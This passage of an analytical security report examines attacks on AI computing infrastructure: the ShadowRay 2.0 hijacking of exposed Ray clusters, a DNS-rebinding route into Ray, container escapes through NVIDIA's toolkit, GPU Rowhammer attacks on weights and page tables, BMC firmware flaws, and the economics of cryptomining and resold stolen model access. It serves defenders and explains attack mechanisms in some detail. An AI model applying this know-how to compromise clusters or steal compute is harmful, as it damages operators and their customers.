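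Finally, the compromised clusters sent the same test job to other Ray dashboards around the world. When a machine responded, the attackers sent it the full malware, and that machine began searching for victims too. The campaign could therefore grow without a central scanner that defenders might identify and block.

Removing the attackers' accounts slowed them only briefly. GitLab deleted their repository on 5 November 2025, after a report from Oligo, and by 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub. In this second wave they added a miner that made better use of GPUs. GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz take the speed as a sign that much of the operation was automated.

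### How large was the campaign?

Oligo used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. People sometimes mistake this figure, the one most often cited for ShadowRay 2.0, for the number of hijacked servers. Some of the exposed servers were honeypots. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how many or give a total for the campaign.

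The growth in exposure is also hard to measure. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the 2025 figure with "the few thousand" servers they saw during their first investigation, which would mean at least a 25-fold increase, but the caption to one of their charts gives a tenfold increase. Part of the growth may come from honeypots that researchers set up after the first campaign became public, but nobody has published a breakdown.

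| Oligo's figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 230,000 servers | Ray servers exposed to the internet, including some honeypots | How many the attackers controlled |
| More than $3 million a year | The on-demand rental price of one compromised cluster | What the attackers earned or the owner lost |
| 240 GB | A compressed archive of code, models and datasets within reach of one server | Whether the attackers copied it |

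On-demand prices are what a cloud provider charges customers who rent by the hour without a long-term contract. Large customers often pay less. The attackers also used only part of the cluster, and probably for much less than a year. Lumelsky and Elbaz separately value compromised "clusters" with thousands of machines at $4 million a year, but do not explain how the two estimates relate.

Judging by the price, most of the nodes in this cluster were probably ordinary servers without expensive GPUs, even though the attackers looked for A100s elsewhere. Three million dollars a year for a thousand nodes is about 34 cents per node per hour, roughly a tenth of the hourly price of a single A100.

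One compromised server had mounted a network file share that held the 240 GB archive. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive contained the company's work from the past few years. They also claim that it would expand to petabytes, which is difficult to believe because even one petabyte would require compression by a factor of more than 4,000, and model weights barely compress. The archive could still be a serious loss even if it is much smaller than they claim.

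Another sign of the campaign's scale is that the attackers' account rose to first place among more than 100 registered miners in a mining pool they joined in the second wave. The hijacked machines were clearly doing a lot of mining by that pool's standards, but the ranking doesn't indicate how many machines there were.

### An attack through the developer's browser

Keeping Ray on a closed network, as its maintainers advised, did not protect against a second flaw, CVE-2025-62593. This flaw let an attacker reach Ray on a developer's computer when the developer visited a malicious web page or loaded a malicious advertisement. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that versions before 2.52.0 had the flaw.

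Browsers normally stop a web page from freely using services that belong to a different site. The attack gets round this with a technique called DNS rebinding:

1. The developer opens a page on a domain that the attacker controls. The domain name initially leads to the attacker's server, which supplies the page and its script.
2. The attacker changes the domain's record so that the same name leads to the developer's own computer.
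3. The script sends another request to that name. The browser treats it as a request to the original site, but it now goes to Ray.
4. Ray receives a job and runs it.

Ray's developers had tried to prevent this by rejecting requests from browsers. Each request includes a label identifying the program that sent it, and Ray refused any request whose label started with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels usually do. But Firefox and Safari let scripts change the label, as web standards allow, so the attacker's request could appear to come from another kind of program. The same method can reach other Ray servers on the developer's network, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*.

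GitHub scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, at "Important", because the attacker needs the developer to visit a malicious page and must also carry out the DNS rebinding. Those conditions make the flaw harder to exploit than an open dashboard, which an attacker can use without any new mistake by the victim.

Attackers have exploited this flaw in Ray. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. A fix had been available for almost nine months by then. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* includes only flaws that attackers have used in real attacks, so the listing is much stronger evidence of exploitation than a severity score. CISA did not publish details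 of the attacks, and it lists their connection to ransomware as "unknown".

This flaw is separate from CVE-2023-48022, which lets strangers submit jobs to an exposed cluster. Updating to version 2.52.0 closes the route through the browser, but it does not stop those submissions unless the operator also turns on authentication.

Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026022317* (2026) describes another missing authentication check, reported in February 2026, which let outsiders use some of the dashboard's delete functions and disrupt the service. This flaw was less serious, because it did not let them run code, and a patch was available.

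### Does Ray now require a key?

Saglam announced Ray's token authentication on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its report on ShadowRay 2.0. All nodes and authorised users share a secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. The test job that started a ShadowRay attack would fail on an exposed cluster with this protection.

Whether the protection is on by default depends on the version. Saglam wrote that it would at first be "an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on until someone disables it. But Ray's *Token Authentication* listed "disabled" as the default, so users actually had to opt in. Ray's later documentation describes a gradual change:

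| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2.52 | No token authentication | No token authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off by default | Off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On when a program starts its own cluster; a head node started by hand uses it only if a token already exists | The operator has to set it up on every node |
| 2.61 onwards | On by default | On by default |

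The entry for 2.61 comes from Ray's documentation for its development version. Under the new default, a head node without a token won't start. Operators can still disable authentication, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. In 2.59, a head node started by hand without a token gives a warning and then runs unprotected.

The new default does not protect clusters that still run older versions. The operators most at risk are probably those who set up a cluster quickly, exposed it and then forgot about it, and they are also unlikely to upgrade.

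Token authentication has limits even when it is turned on. All users share one token, so Ray can't use it to tell them apart or to give a junior researcher fewer rights than an administrator. The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it as plain text. Unless the operator adds encryption, Ray also sends the token unencrypted, so anyone monitoring the network can copy it. Ray's developers still advise against exposing a cluster directly to the internet without encryption.

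An attacker who gets in by another route may also find the token on the machine. On Kubernetes, Ray's management software can generate a token and put it in Ray's environment variables, and the ShadowRay attackers searched environment variables for passwords. An attacker with a valid token could again submit jobs and use the scheduler to reach every node. Intruders still target Ray, and the SANSAR intrusion of October 2026 also began with Ray.

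## What keeps customers on shared GPUs apart, and how does it fail?

Ray leaves job isolation to whoever runs the platform, so a company that rents out GPUs needs other barriers between its customers, who are strangers and may run any code. Researchers have broken several of these barriers in laboratories and at a hacking contest. CISA has confirmed real attacks on one of them, the management controller.

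### The barriers

The cheapest way to separate customers is to run their programs in containers. A container ordinarily hides other customers' programs from the one running inside it, but all containers on a node share the host's kernel and GPU driver, and a flaw in either can expose every customer on that node.

A virtual machine (VM) is a stronger barrier because it imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor divides the real hardware among the VMs. A customer who becomes root inside a VM controls only that VM, unless they also find a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware.

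The operator must also decide how customers share the GPU itself. With time-slicing, their programs take turns on the whole card. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives the default turn as 250 milliseconds. One customer's data can stay in the card's memory while another's program runs. The card separates the programs with page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. A program therefore has no address for another customer's data, even if that data sits in the next row of the same memory chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides the card into partitions with separate memory channels, so two customers' data never lies in the same block of a chip.

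A GPU can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the CPU. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks each access and allows it only if the operating system has opened that part of memory to the device. Without the IOMMU, whoever controls the GPU may be able to reach all of the server's memory.

Finally, the operator can wipe the GPU's memory between jobs.

| Barrier | What it stops | What customers still share |
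| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | Ordinary access to other customers' files and processes | The kernel, the GPU driver and the software that prepares containers |
| Virtual machine | Takeover of the host through a customer's own kernel | The hypervisor and the hardware |
| Time-slicing with page tables | Reading or writing a neighbour's GPU memory by address | The memory chips, down to adjacent rows |
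| Partitioned GPU (MIG) | Placing two customers' data in the same block of memory | The card, its driver and its link to the host |
| IOMMU | Access by the GPU to most of the host's memory | The buffers that the driver and the GPU use to communicate |
| Wiping between jobs | Reading the previous customer's leftovers | Everything, while two customers use the card at once; the server's firmware, afterwards |

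### How a container can take over its host

A container has no access to a GPU until software outside it makes the connection, and that software needs high privileges on the host. For NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this by running a helper program as each container starts. The helper belongs to the operator, but it works on a container image supplied by the customer. If something in the image can change what the helper does, the customer gains the helper's privileges.

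CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw of this kind. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper ran as a privileged process on the host but inherited environment variables (named settings) from the customer's image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra code library before it does anything else. The helper's working folder at that point was the container's file system, so the variable could point to a library that the customer had put in the image. The helper then loaded the customer's code and ran it as root on the host. The attacker needed only three lines in the file used to build the image.

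An attacker with root on the host can access the data and models of every customer on that machine. NVIDIA's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes, lists data tampering and denial of service among the possible results. A firewall does not help, because the attack arrives inside the image. Wiz therefore advised operators to start by patching hosts that run images from strangers, as those at model hubs do, whether or not the hosts are reachable from the internet.

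The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable in only one mode. Operators could install version 1.17.8 or switch off the part of the helper that caused the problem. In 2024 Wiz had disclosed an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also let a container take over its host. Wiz's researchers also used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

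There is much less evidence that criminals have used these flaws. NVIDIA learned of CVE-2025-23266 on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate new attacks, and published its security bulletin on 15 July. CISA listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. But CISA made that assessment on 18 July, one day after Wiz published working attack code, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

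Wiz concludes that operators shouldn't rely on containers alone and should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security, but repeated host takeovers through the same toolkit support this advice.

### Rowhammer

An operator can remove a flawed helper by updating it. Rowhammer is harder to remove because it exploits the way memory chips work.

Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and many rows form a bank. To read any cell, the chip has to activate its whole row. Charges leak away, so the memory refreshes every row on a fixed schedule. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its charge, which flips its bit. The attacker never accesses the data in the neighbouring row by address,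 so page tables offer no protection.

Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary processors' memory for over a decade before GPUHammer, the first such attack on a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, had to solve three problems:

- NVIDIA does not publish which addresses lie in which row. The researchers worked this out from timing, because reading two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading from two different banks.
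- GPU memory responds slowly, so a single thread of a program can't activate rows fast enough. The researchers used many threads in parallel, which raised the rate almost sevenfold.
- The chips contain a defence that watches for busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only 16 rows per bank, so the researchers added decoy rows until it lost track of the ones that mattered.

Such an attack works only with a narrow range of row counts. On the RTX A6000, a workstation card, the memory completes a refresh cycle in about 23 milliseconds, divided into some 16,384 intervals. The attack fits 24 activations into each interval, or about 393,000 per cycle. The weakest cell the researchers found needed 12,300 activations of a nearby row. An attacker who spreads activations evenly needs at least 17 rows to overwhelm the defence, but with more than about 31, no row reaches that threshold.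 With 24 rows, each gets about 16,400 activations.

Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on each of three GPUs for 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. They found eight flipped bits on an A6000 and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100, a data-centre GPU.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight bits among 48 gigabytes seems negligible, but the effect depends on where a flip lands. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that form a number $e$, and ten fraction bits that form a number $f$. For ordinary values, the weight is

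$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.09375 equals $1.5 \times 2^{-4}$, and its exponent bits are 01011, or 11 in decimal. If the first of those bits flips from 0 to 1, the exponent bits become 11011, or 27, and the weight becomes $1.5 \times 2^{12} = 6{,}144$, which is 65,536 times larger. The model then multiplies one of its inputs by thousands, which outweighs everything else in the sum and carries the error into later layers. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight changes only to about 0.09381.

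The experiment produced both outcomes. The victim was a program running five image-recognition models in turn, and two of the flips the researchers tried hit the top exponent bit. One of them cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Two other flips hit the fraction and changed no model's accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

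These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the weak bit under a different weight each time. But an attacker wouldn't need many, since the average accuracy loss across the models passed 99% after eight.

The attacker must also get the victim's weights into memory that contains a weak bit. The researchers first found such a bit in memory their own program held, then released that memory just before the victim's program requested some. This worked because both programs used a memory manager that immediately reassigns released memory. NVIDIA's standard method waits longer, and the researchers did not try the attack against it. They also found no bit flip that could do comparable damage to 32-bit weights. According to Lin and colleagues, MIG would stop this kind of tampering, as would NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which gives a whole GPU to one encrypted VM.

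### NVIDIA's first answer was error correction

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended that owners turn on error-correcting code (ECC). With ECC, the memory stores eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. When it reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the memory corrects it. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the memory can report an error but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the memory changes a healthy bit and reports nothing unusual.

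GPUHammer produced only single-bit flips, which ECC would have corrected. On the A6000, ECC slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory, so many owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on a later attack, reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In 2026, researchers moved from attacking model weights to attacking the GPU's page tables, which sit in the same memory. If a bit flip changes where an entry points, the attacker's program can end up with access to another page table. It can then edit that table to reach any of the GPU's memory. An entry also specifies whether an address is on the card or in the host's main memory, so the attacker can point the GPU at the host's memory and gain root access to the host. The GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, but GPUBreach worked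 with it on. Tom's Hardware reported 1,171 bit flips from GeForge on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

### GPUThor

That solution worked for about a year, until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused so many bit flips that two or three began to fall within the same 16 bytes.

Earlier attacks used most of their activations on decoys because they gave every row an equal share. Repeating requests for the important row didn't help, since the GPU merges repeated requests from the same group of threads into one activation. The researchers found that it doesn't merge requests from different groups for different parts of the row, and that the memory's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. They designed a six-interval pattern that activates the important row repeatedly in the first five intervals and only decoys in the last. A row now receives up to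 110,000 activations per refresh cycle, about nine times the number needed to flip bits in the weakest cells.

The researchers compared the two attacks on four banks of each vulnerable card, with ECC off:

| GPU | Memory type | Flips with GPUHammer's pattern | Flips with GPUThor | Root access with ECC on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 22 | 57,247 | Demonstrated |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 658 | 94,389 | Not tested |
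| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 19 | 18,756 | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 23 | 18,192 | Not tested |

With ECC off, an ordinary program could gain root access in about a minute on all four cards. GPUHammer's pattern would have taken nearly 22 hours on the A6000. In the same campaign, two bits flipped within 16 bytes in 387 places, and three bits did so in two places, both on the A5000.

The researchers owned only the A6000. They rented the other cards from cloud providers that did not let customers turn on ECC, so they could test the attack against ECC only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access under ECC on all four cards, which the paper does not show.

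On that card, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC could detect but not repair, at about one an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for five and a half hours a day. The card also retires a damaged row after each such error. Within 18 hours, one bank had its ninth error and ran out of spare rows, and the card marked itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

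The researchers gained root access with ECC on in two ways. In the first, three bits flipped together, ECC wrongly changed a fourth, and the attacker's program kept running with a corrupted page table. This worked even with the IOMMU on, but the researchers found only one such triple flip. The second way uses the detectable errors, of which 26 were suitable. The GPU's driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop programs after an error, and the attacker needs less than one millisecond to overwrite the record of his own privileges in the host's memory. This requires the IOMMU to be off, which is a common default on Ubuntu, according to the paper.

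Either way, the attacker first spends about four days searching for usable bits, and the attack then takes under two minutes. The attacker must also be alone on the card, because the attack relies on predicting where the card's memory manager will place data. The ECC experiments therefore show a user taking over the host, but not one customer tampering with another on a time-sliced GPU. However, root on the host also exposes any other customers who run containers there on other cards.

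In August 2026 NVIDIA published new guidance, relayed by OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but now wants owners to combine it with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review how they share GPUs. It says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to root on the host. "Limit" is the safer word, given the triple flip. Switching on the IOMMU is still well worth doing, because it removes the route that offered 26 usable errors and leaves the one that offered a single flip.

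### Are data-centre GPUs vulnerable?

The largest training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. Nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on such a GPU. GPUHammer failed on the A100, and GPUThor failed on the A30, an older data-centre card with HBM. GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM. The A10 has the same memory type and GPU chip design as the vulnerable A6000, so memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable.

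These failures are only modestly reassuring. GPUThor tested one gigabyte on each of the extra cards, using patterns tuned for different memory. Laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU have produced bit flips after about 20,000 activations, not far above the A6000's 12,300. Newer stacked memory also corrects errors inside the chip, which can repair single flips and so hide them from researchers.

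GPU Rowhammer remains a laboratory attack. A threat bulletin on Mondaq in late August 2026 found no reported evidence of anyone using GPUThor, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective". An attacker must first get a program onto the card, so that description is fair for a company whose own staff are the only users of its GPUs, but in a public cloud every customer can already run programs on the cards.

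### The controller beneath the operating system

A provider can avoid simultaneous sharing by renting out whole servers, which the industry calls bare-metal cloud. Customers then use the same machine one after another, and the provider reinstalls it in between. The BMC becomes important during this handover.

Reinstalling a server erases its disks and writes a new operating system to them, but it doesn't touch the BMC's firmware, which runs on its own processor and is stored on a separate chip. An intruder who alters that firmware still controls the BMC after the reinstallation, and through it the server. He can also tamper with the firmware that starts the main processor. Operators often use the BMC to install the new system, so they may be relying on a compromised component to remove the intruder. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recalls that in 2019 the company's researchers implanted BMC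 firmware in rented bare-metal servers, and the implant survived the change of customer.

CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, gave attackers an easy way into many of these controllers. MegaRAC is BMC software that the company AMI supplies to server makers. It doesn't require a login for management commands that the server's own operating system sends over an internal connection. An outsider could alter one field in a web request to make commands appear to come from the server itself, and so gain full administrative control of the BMC. The *July 2 Advisory* from Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

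AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and operators had to take machines out of service to install it. The Hacker News (2025) named three models confirmed to be affected, including the HPE Cray XD670, a server designed for training AI models. At that point there was no evidence of attacks. On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

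So attackers have used this flaw outside the laboratory, but CISA did not publish who they were or what they attacked, and nobody has publicly linked the attacks to an AI cluster. Eclypsium, which found the flaw and sells firmware security, warns that an intruder could trap thousands of servers in endless restarts or damage them with excess voltage. The BMC's powers would allow both, but Eclypsium gives no case of either. Security software on the server can't inspect the BMC, but an operator can watch the BMC's own traffic on the management network, so Eclypsium's claim that network monitoring is "blind" to a compromised BMC is too strong.

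NIST recommends a dedicated management network, which keeps most outsiders away from the BMC. It may not stop a bare-metal customer, who is already on the server and might reach the BMC through the internal connection unless the provider has closed it. To be sure the machine is clean, the provider has to rewrite the BMC's firmware from a trusted copy before the next customer arrives, without relying on the old firmware to do it.

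## What does mining on stolen GPUs earn, and what does it cost the owner?

In November 2026, a thief who mined the cryptocurrency Ravencoin on a stolen server with eight A100 GPUs would have earned about $3 a day. Renting that server would have cost its owner several hundred dollars a day. A miner who paid that rent would lose money, but a thief pays for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so nearly everything he mines is profit.

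### How a pool pays

A pool measures each miner's work by setting an easier target than the network's. Miners call a guess that meets the easier target a share. Most shares don't meet the network's target, but a machine finds them at a rate proportional to its hash rate, so the pool can count shares instead of trusting what miners claim about their hardware.

Some pools pay a fixed amount for each share, whether or not the pool finds a block. Others use PPLNS ("pay per last N shares"), which divides the reward for each block the pool finds among the miners who sent the most recent shares. 2CryptoCalc's *Ravencoin Mining Profit Calculator RVN* lists one PPLNS pool, 2Miners, with a 1% fee and a minimum payout of 10 Ravencoin, worth less than two cents in November 2026. Kryptex's *Ravencoin (RVN)* advertises hourly payouts from the pool that the PoeLLM malware used. Small, frequent payouts let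 a thief move the money before anyone asks the pool to freeze his balance.

Joining a pool takes very little setup. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), a study by the security company Sysdig, describes a typical settings file for XMRig, the most common Monero miner. The file lists the pool, the coin and the wallet to pay, so thousands of stolen machines can pay into one wallet.

### Which coins suit a stolen server

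Mining Bitcoin on stolen GPUs earns almost nothing, because other miners use chips built only to compute Bitcoin's hash, which are far faster. Thieves instead look for coins designed to make such chips hard to build.

Monero is the usual choice for mining on ordinary processors (CPUs). Each guess in its formula, RandomX, involves running a small, randomly generated program. A chip that does this well needs fast local memory and the ability to follow unpredictable instructions, which makes it much like a CPU. GPUs are bad at it because they are built to perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Monero also hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, which makes stolen proceeds hard to trace. Lang adds that Monero is popular because most cloud servers have no GPU.

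Ravencoin suits GPUs because its mining algorithm, KawPow, relies more on fast memory than on specialised circuitry. KawPow repeatedly reads from a large file, which 2CryptoCalc lists as 5.374 gigabytes. Cards can't pool their memory, so each must hold its own copy, but an A100 has plenty of room.

AI servers have both CPUs and GPUs, and intruders often run a miner on each. Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* describes an intruder who found an exposed copy of Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, on a customer's training machine. The intruder mined Monero on the CPU and Ravencoin on the GPU. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign against ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, that mined Monero on CPUs and Conflux on GPUs.

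Until September 2022, Ethereum was the obvious coin to mine on a GPU. That month it replaced mining with proof of stake, in which new blocks are added by people who lock up coins as a deposit. Many owners of mining GPUs sold their cards, and others moved to smaller coins, where more machines then competed for the same number of new coins. Lang wrote that GPU mining would be more lucrative than mining Monero, but his prices dated from around April 2022, when Ethereum still rewarded miners.

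### A worked example

A miner's expected revenue per hour is its share of the network's hash rate, multiplied by the value of the coins that the network issues in an hour:

$$R = \frac{h}{H} \times \frac{3600}{t} \times B \times p$$

Here $h$ is the machine's hash rate, $H$ the whole network's, $t$ the number of seconds between blocks, $B$ the number of new coins per block and $p$ the price of one coin.

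Kryptex's *NVIDIA A100*, last updated on 28 April 2026, gives one A100 a hash rate of 70 million guesses per second on Ravencoin, so eight cards make 0.56 billion. MiningBoard's *Ravencoin Price* put the network at 474.47 billion at the start of November 2026, with 1,250 new coins every 60 seconds and a price of $0.0014 on 2 November. The server's revenue is then

$$R = \frac{0.56}{474.47} \times 60 \times 1{,}250 \times \$0.0014 \approx \$0.124 \text{ per hour},$$

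or $2.97 a day before the pool's fee. A miner that limited itself to about 60% of the hardware, as Wiz reports of ShadowRay 2.0, would earn about $1.80.

The network's hash rate is the least certain of these inputs because it is estimated, not counted machine by machine. 2Miners says it calculates the figure from the difficulty of the current puzzle and how quickly miners are solving it. The estimate varies a lot. Roughly eight days later, MiningBoard gave 524.79 billion, which would reduce the same server's earnings to $2.69 at an unchanged price.

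The server's daily earnings are fairly stable over longer periods. On 13 December 2025, according to CoinWarz's *Ravencoin Hashrate Chart*, a coin was worth $0.0072 and the network ran at 4,250 billion guesses per second. Each block then paid 2,500 coins. The same server would have earned $3.42 a day at that time, only 45 cents more than in November 2026, even though the hourly value of new coins fell by about 90% between the two dates. Most of the network's hash rate disappeared over the same period, presumably because honest miners stopped when the rewards no longer covered their electricity. A thief doesn't pay for the electricity, so he can keep mining, and his share grows as other miners leave.

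A thief's income from Ravencoin is limited however many servers he steals, because the whole network issued only about $2,520 worth of coins a day. If he added 1,000 such servers and nobody else left, he would supply 54% of the network's computing power and earn about $1,360 a day, but each server would bring in $1.36 instead of $2.97. He could spread the servers over several coins, but the other small networks have the same limit.

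Newer cards and more profitable coins earn somewhat more. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3* lists the A100's successor at 255 million guesses per second, enough for eight cards to earn about $11 a day on Ravencoin. Kryptex estimates that an A100 mining the most profitable coin of the day makes $275 a year after electricity, or about $6 a day for eight cards.

### What the owner loses for each dollar mined

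Lumelsky and Elbaz quote $3 to $4 an hour for renting one A100, so the eight-GPU server costs $576 to $768 a day. At that price, the owner loses $190 to $260 for every dollar the thief mines.

That range assumes that the thief starts extra machines on the owner's account, or that mining displaces all the owner's work. It also depends heavily on the price of a GPU-hour. MiningBoard's *Nvidia A100 SXM* lists an A100 for rent at $1.29 an hour, well under half the price that Lumelsky and Elbaz quote. An owner whose GPUs would otherwise have sat idle loses little more than the electricity, which MiningBoard puts at $0.96 a day per card, assuming 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

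| How to value the loss | Owner's loss per day, eight A100s | Loss per dollar mined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud rental at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour | $576 to $768 | $190 to $260 |
| Market rental at $1.29 per GPU-hour | $248 | $83 |
| Electricity for the GPUs only | $7.68 | $2.60 |

According to the same MiningBoard page, one A100 mines about $0.30 worth of coins a day with KawPow. That is less than a third of what its electricity costs, so an owner paying for the electricity would have no reason to mine.

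The best-known published estimate is Lang's, which newspapers still repeat, that victims lose $53 for every dollar mined. Lang's team found payments of about 40 Monero, worth about $8,100, to wallets they linked to TeamTNT, the group that spread a mining worm through cloud servers. The researchers then mined Monero on many types of Amazon server and found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. Multiplying that by the number of coins gives a total cost to the victims of roughly $430,000.

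The $430,000 is therefore an estimate of what the mining would have cost on Amazon, not a total of actual bills. TeamTNT attacked any open server it could find, and some of those probably cost their owners less. The ratio also depends on Monero's price. If the price had been twice as high that April, the same mining would have given a ratio of about 27. I would treat 53 as a reasonable figure for rented CPUs in 2022, but not for cryptojacking in general.

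The ratio was much lower in one criminal case. The US Department of Justice announced in August 2025 that a Nebraska man had mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency while running up more than $3.5 million in cloud fees, according to Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* (2026). He ran up about $3.50 in fees for every dollar he mined, and was sentenced to a year in prison.

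### What miners have really taken

The few mining earnings that researchers have measured are small. In Sysdig's Open WebUI case, the attacker's Ravencoin wallet held around $700. This is only part of what the attacker made, because the researchers could not see the balance of the Monero wallet. Some of the $700 may also have come from other victims.

For comparison, Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* follows a criminal who has infected ordinary PCs with fake software installers since at least late 2023. Four wallets had received 27.88 Monero, worth about $5,600 at the price Lang used, though the price has changed since. Machines were still mining for those wallets. TeamTNT reportedly mined its 40 coins during a period when it broke into more than 10,000 devices, so the traced income was less than a dollar per device.

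Small mining earnings can add up when an infection goes unnoticed. According to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*, Cybernews researchers found 98 Open WebUI servers with no authentication, 45 of them already compromised, and some infections had lasted for over a year. At November's rate, a year of mining on an eight-A100 server would earn about $1,100.

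Hindustan Times mentions a larger case, in which a man was arrested in Ukraine in 2024 on suspicion of mining nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency over two years. Neither criminal cases nor security companies' research shows what a typical thief earns, because police and prosecutors pursue the biggest thieves and security companies study whatever malware reaches them.

Monero earnings are hard to measure because Monero's ledger doesn't reveal wallet balances, whereas anyone can look up a Ravencoin wallet on the public ledger. Elastic's researchers got round this by extracting wallet addresses from the malware and checking them against mining pools, some of which publish what they have paid to each wallet. TeamTNT prevented this by putting a relay between its victims and the pool, so that only the relay held the wallet address. A thief can also use wallets that nobody has linked to him, so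 Lang thinks his own total is probably well below the real one. Even with a complete count of the coins, the dollar figure would be uncertain because outsiders don't know when the thief sold them.

### Selling access to language models

LLMjacking, the theft of access to language models, costs victims far more per day than mining on stolen GPUs. In several cases that Google's security researchers and its subsidiary Mandiant handled in 2026, intruders ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026).

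Earlier figures of this size were mostly estimates. Clark (2026) recalls in *LLMjacking evolved* that Sysdig, which coined the term "LLMjacking", modelled a worst case of $46,000 a day in May 2024. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost above $100,000 because newer models were more expensive to run. MSSP Alert reports that one actual victim that year owed $30,000 after three hours.

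Google's researchers describe one group that breaks into companies and steals keys, and another that pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions to it. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The researchers infer from the price that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call. The service has had several outages, probably when victims noticed and cancelled their keys.

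The customers include people banned by a model provider and people in sanctioned countries. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes another marketplace that sold access through Telegram and Discord and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. In May 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike watched an attacker send nearly 200,000 requests through one stolen account in two minutes, before the cloud provider's rate limits slowed the attacker down. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the requests varied in length and went to several models, and that many seemed to come from paying customers.

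These figures are what victims were billed, and the sellers' income is much less clear. Two subscribers paying $60 a month each would bring in about $4 a day, more than eight stolen A100s would earn by mining Ravencoin.

### Is mining still the best use of a stolen AI server?

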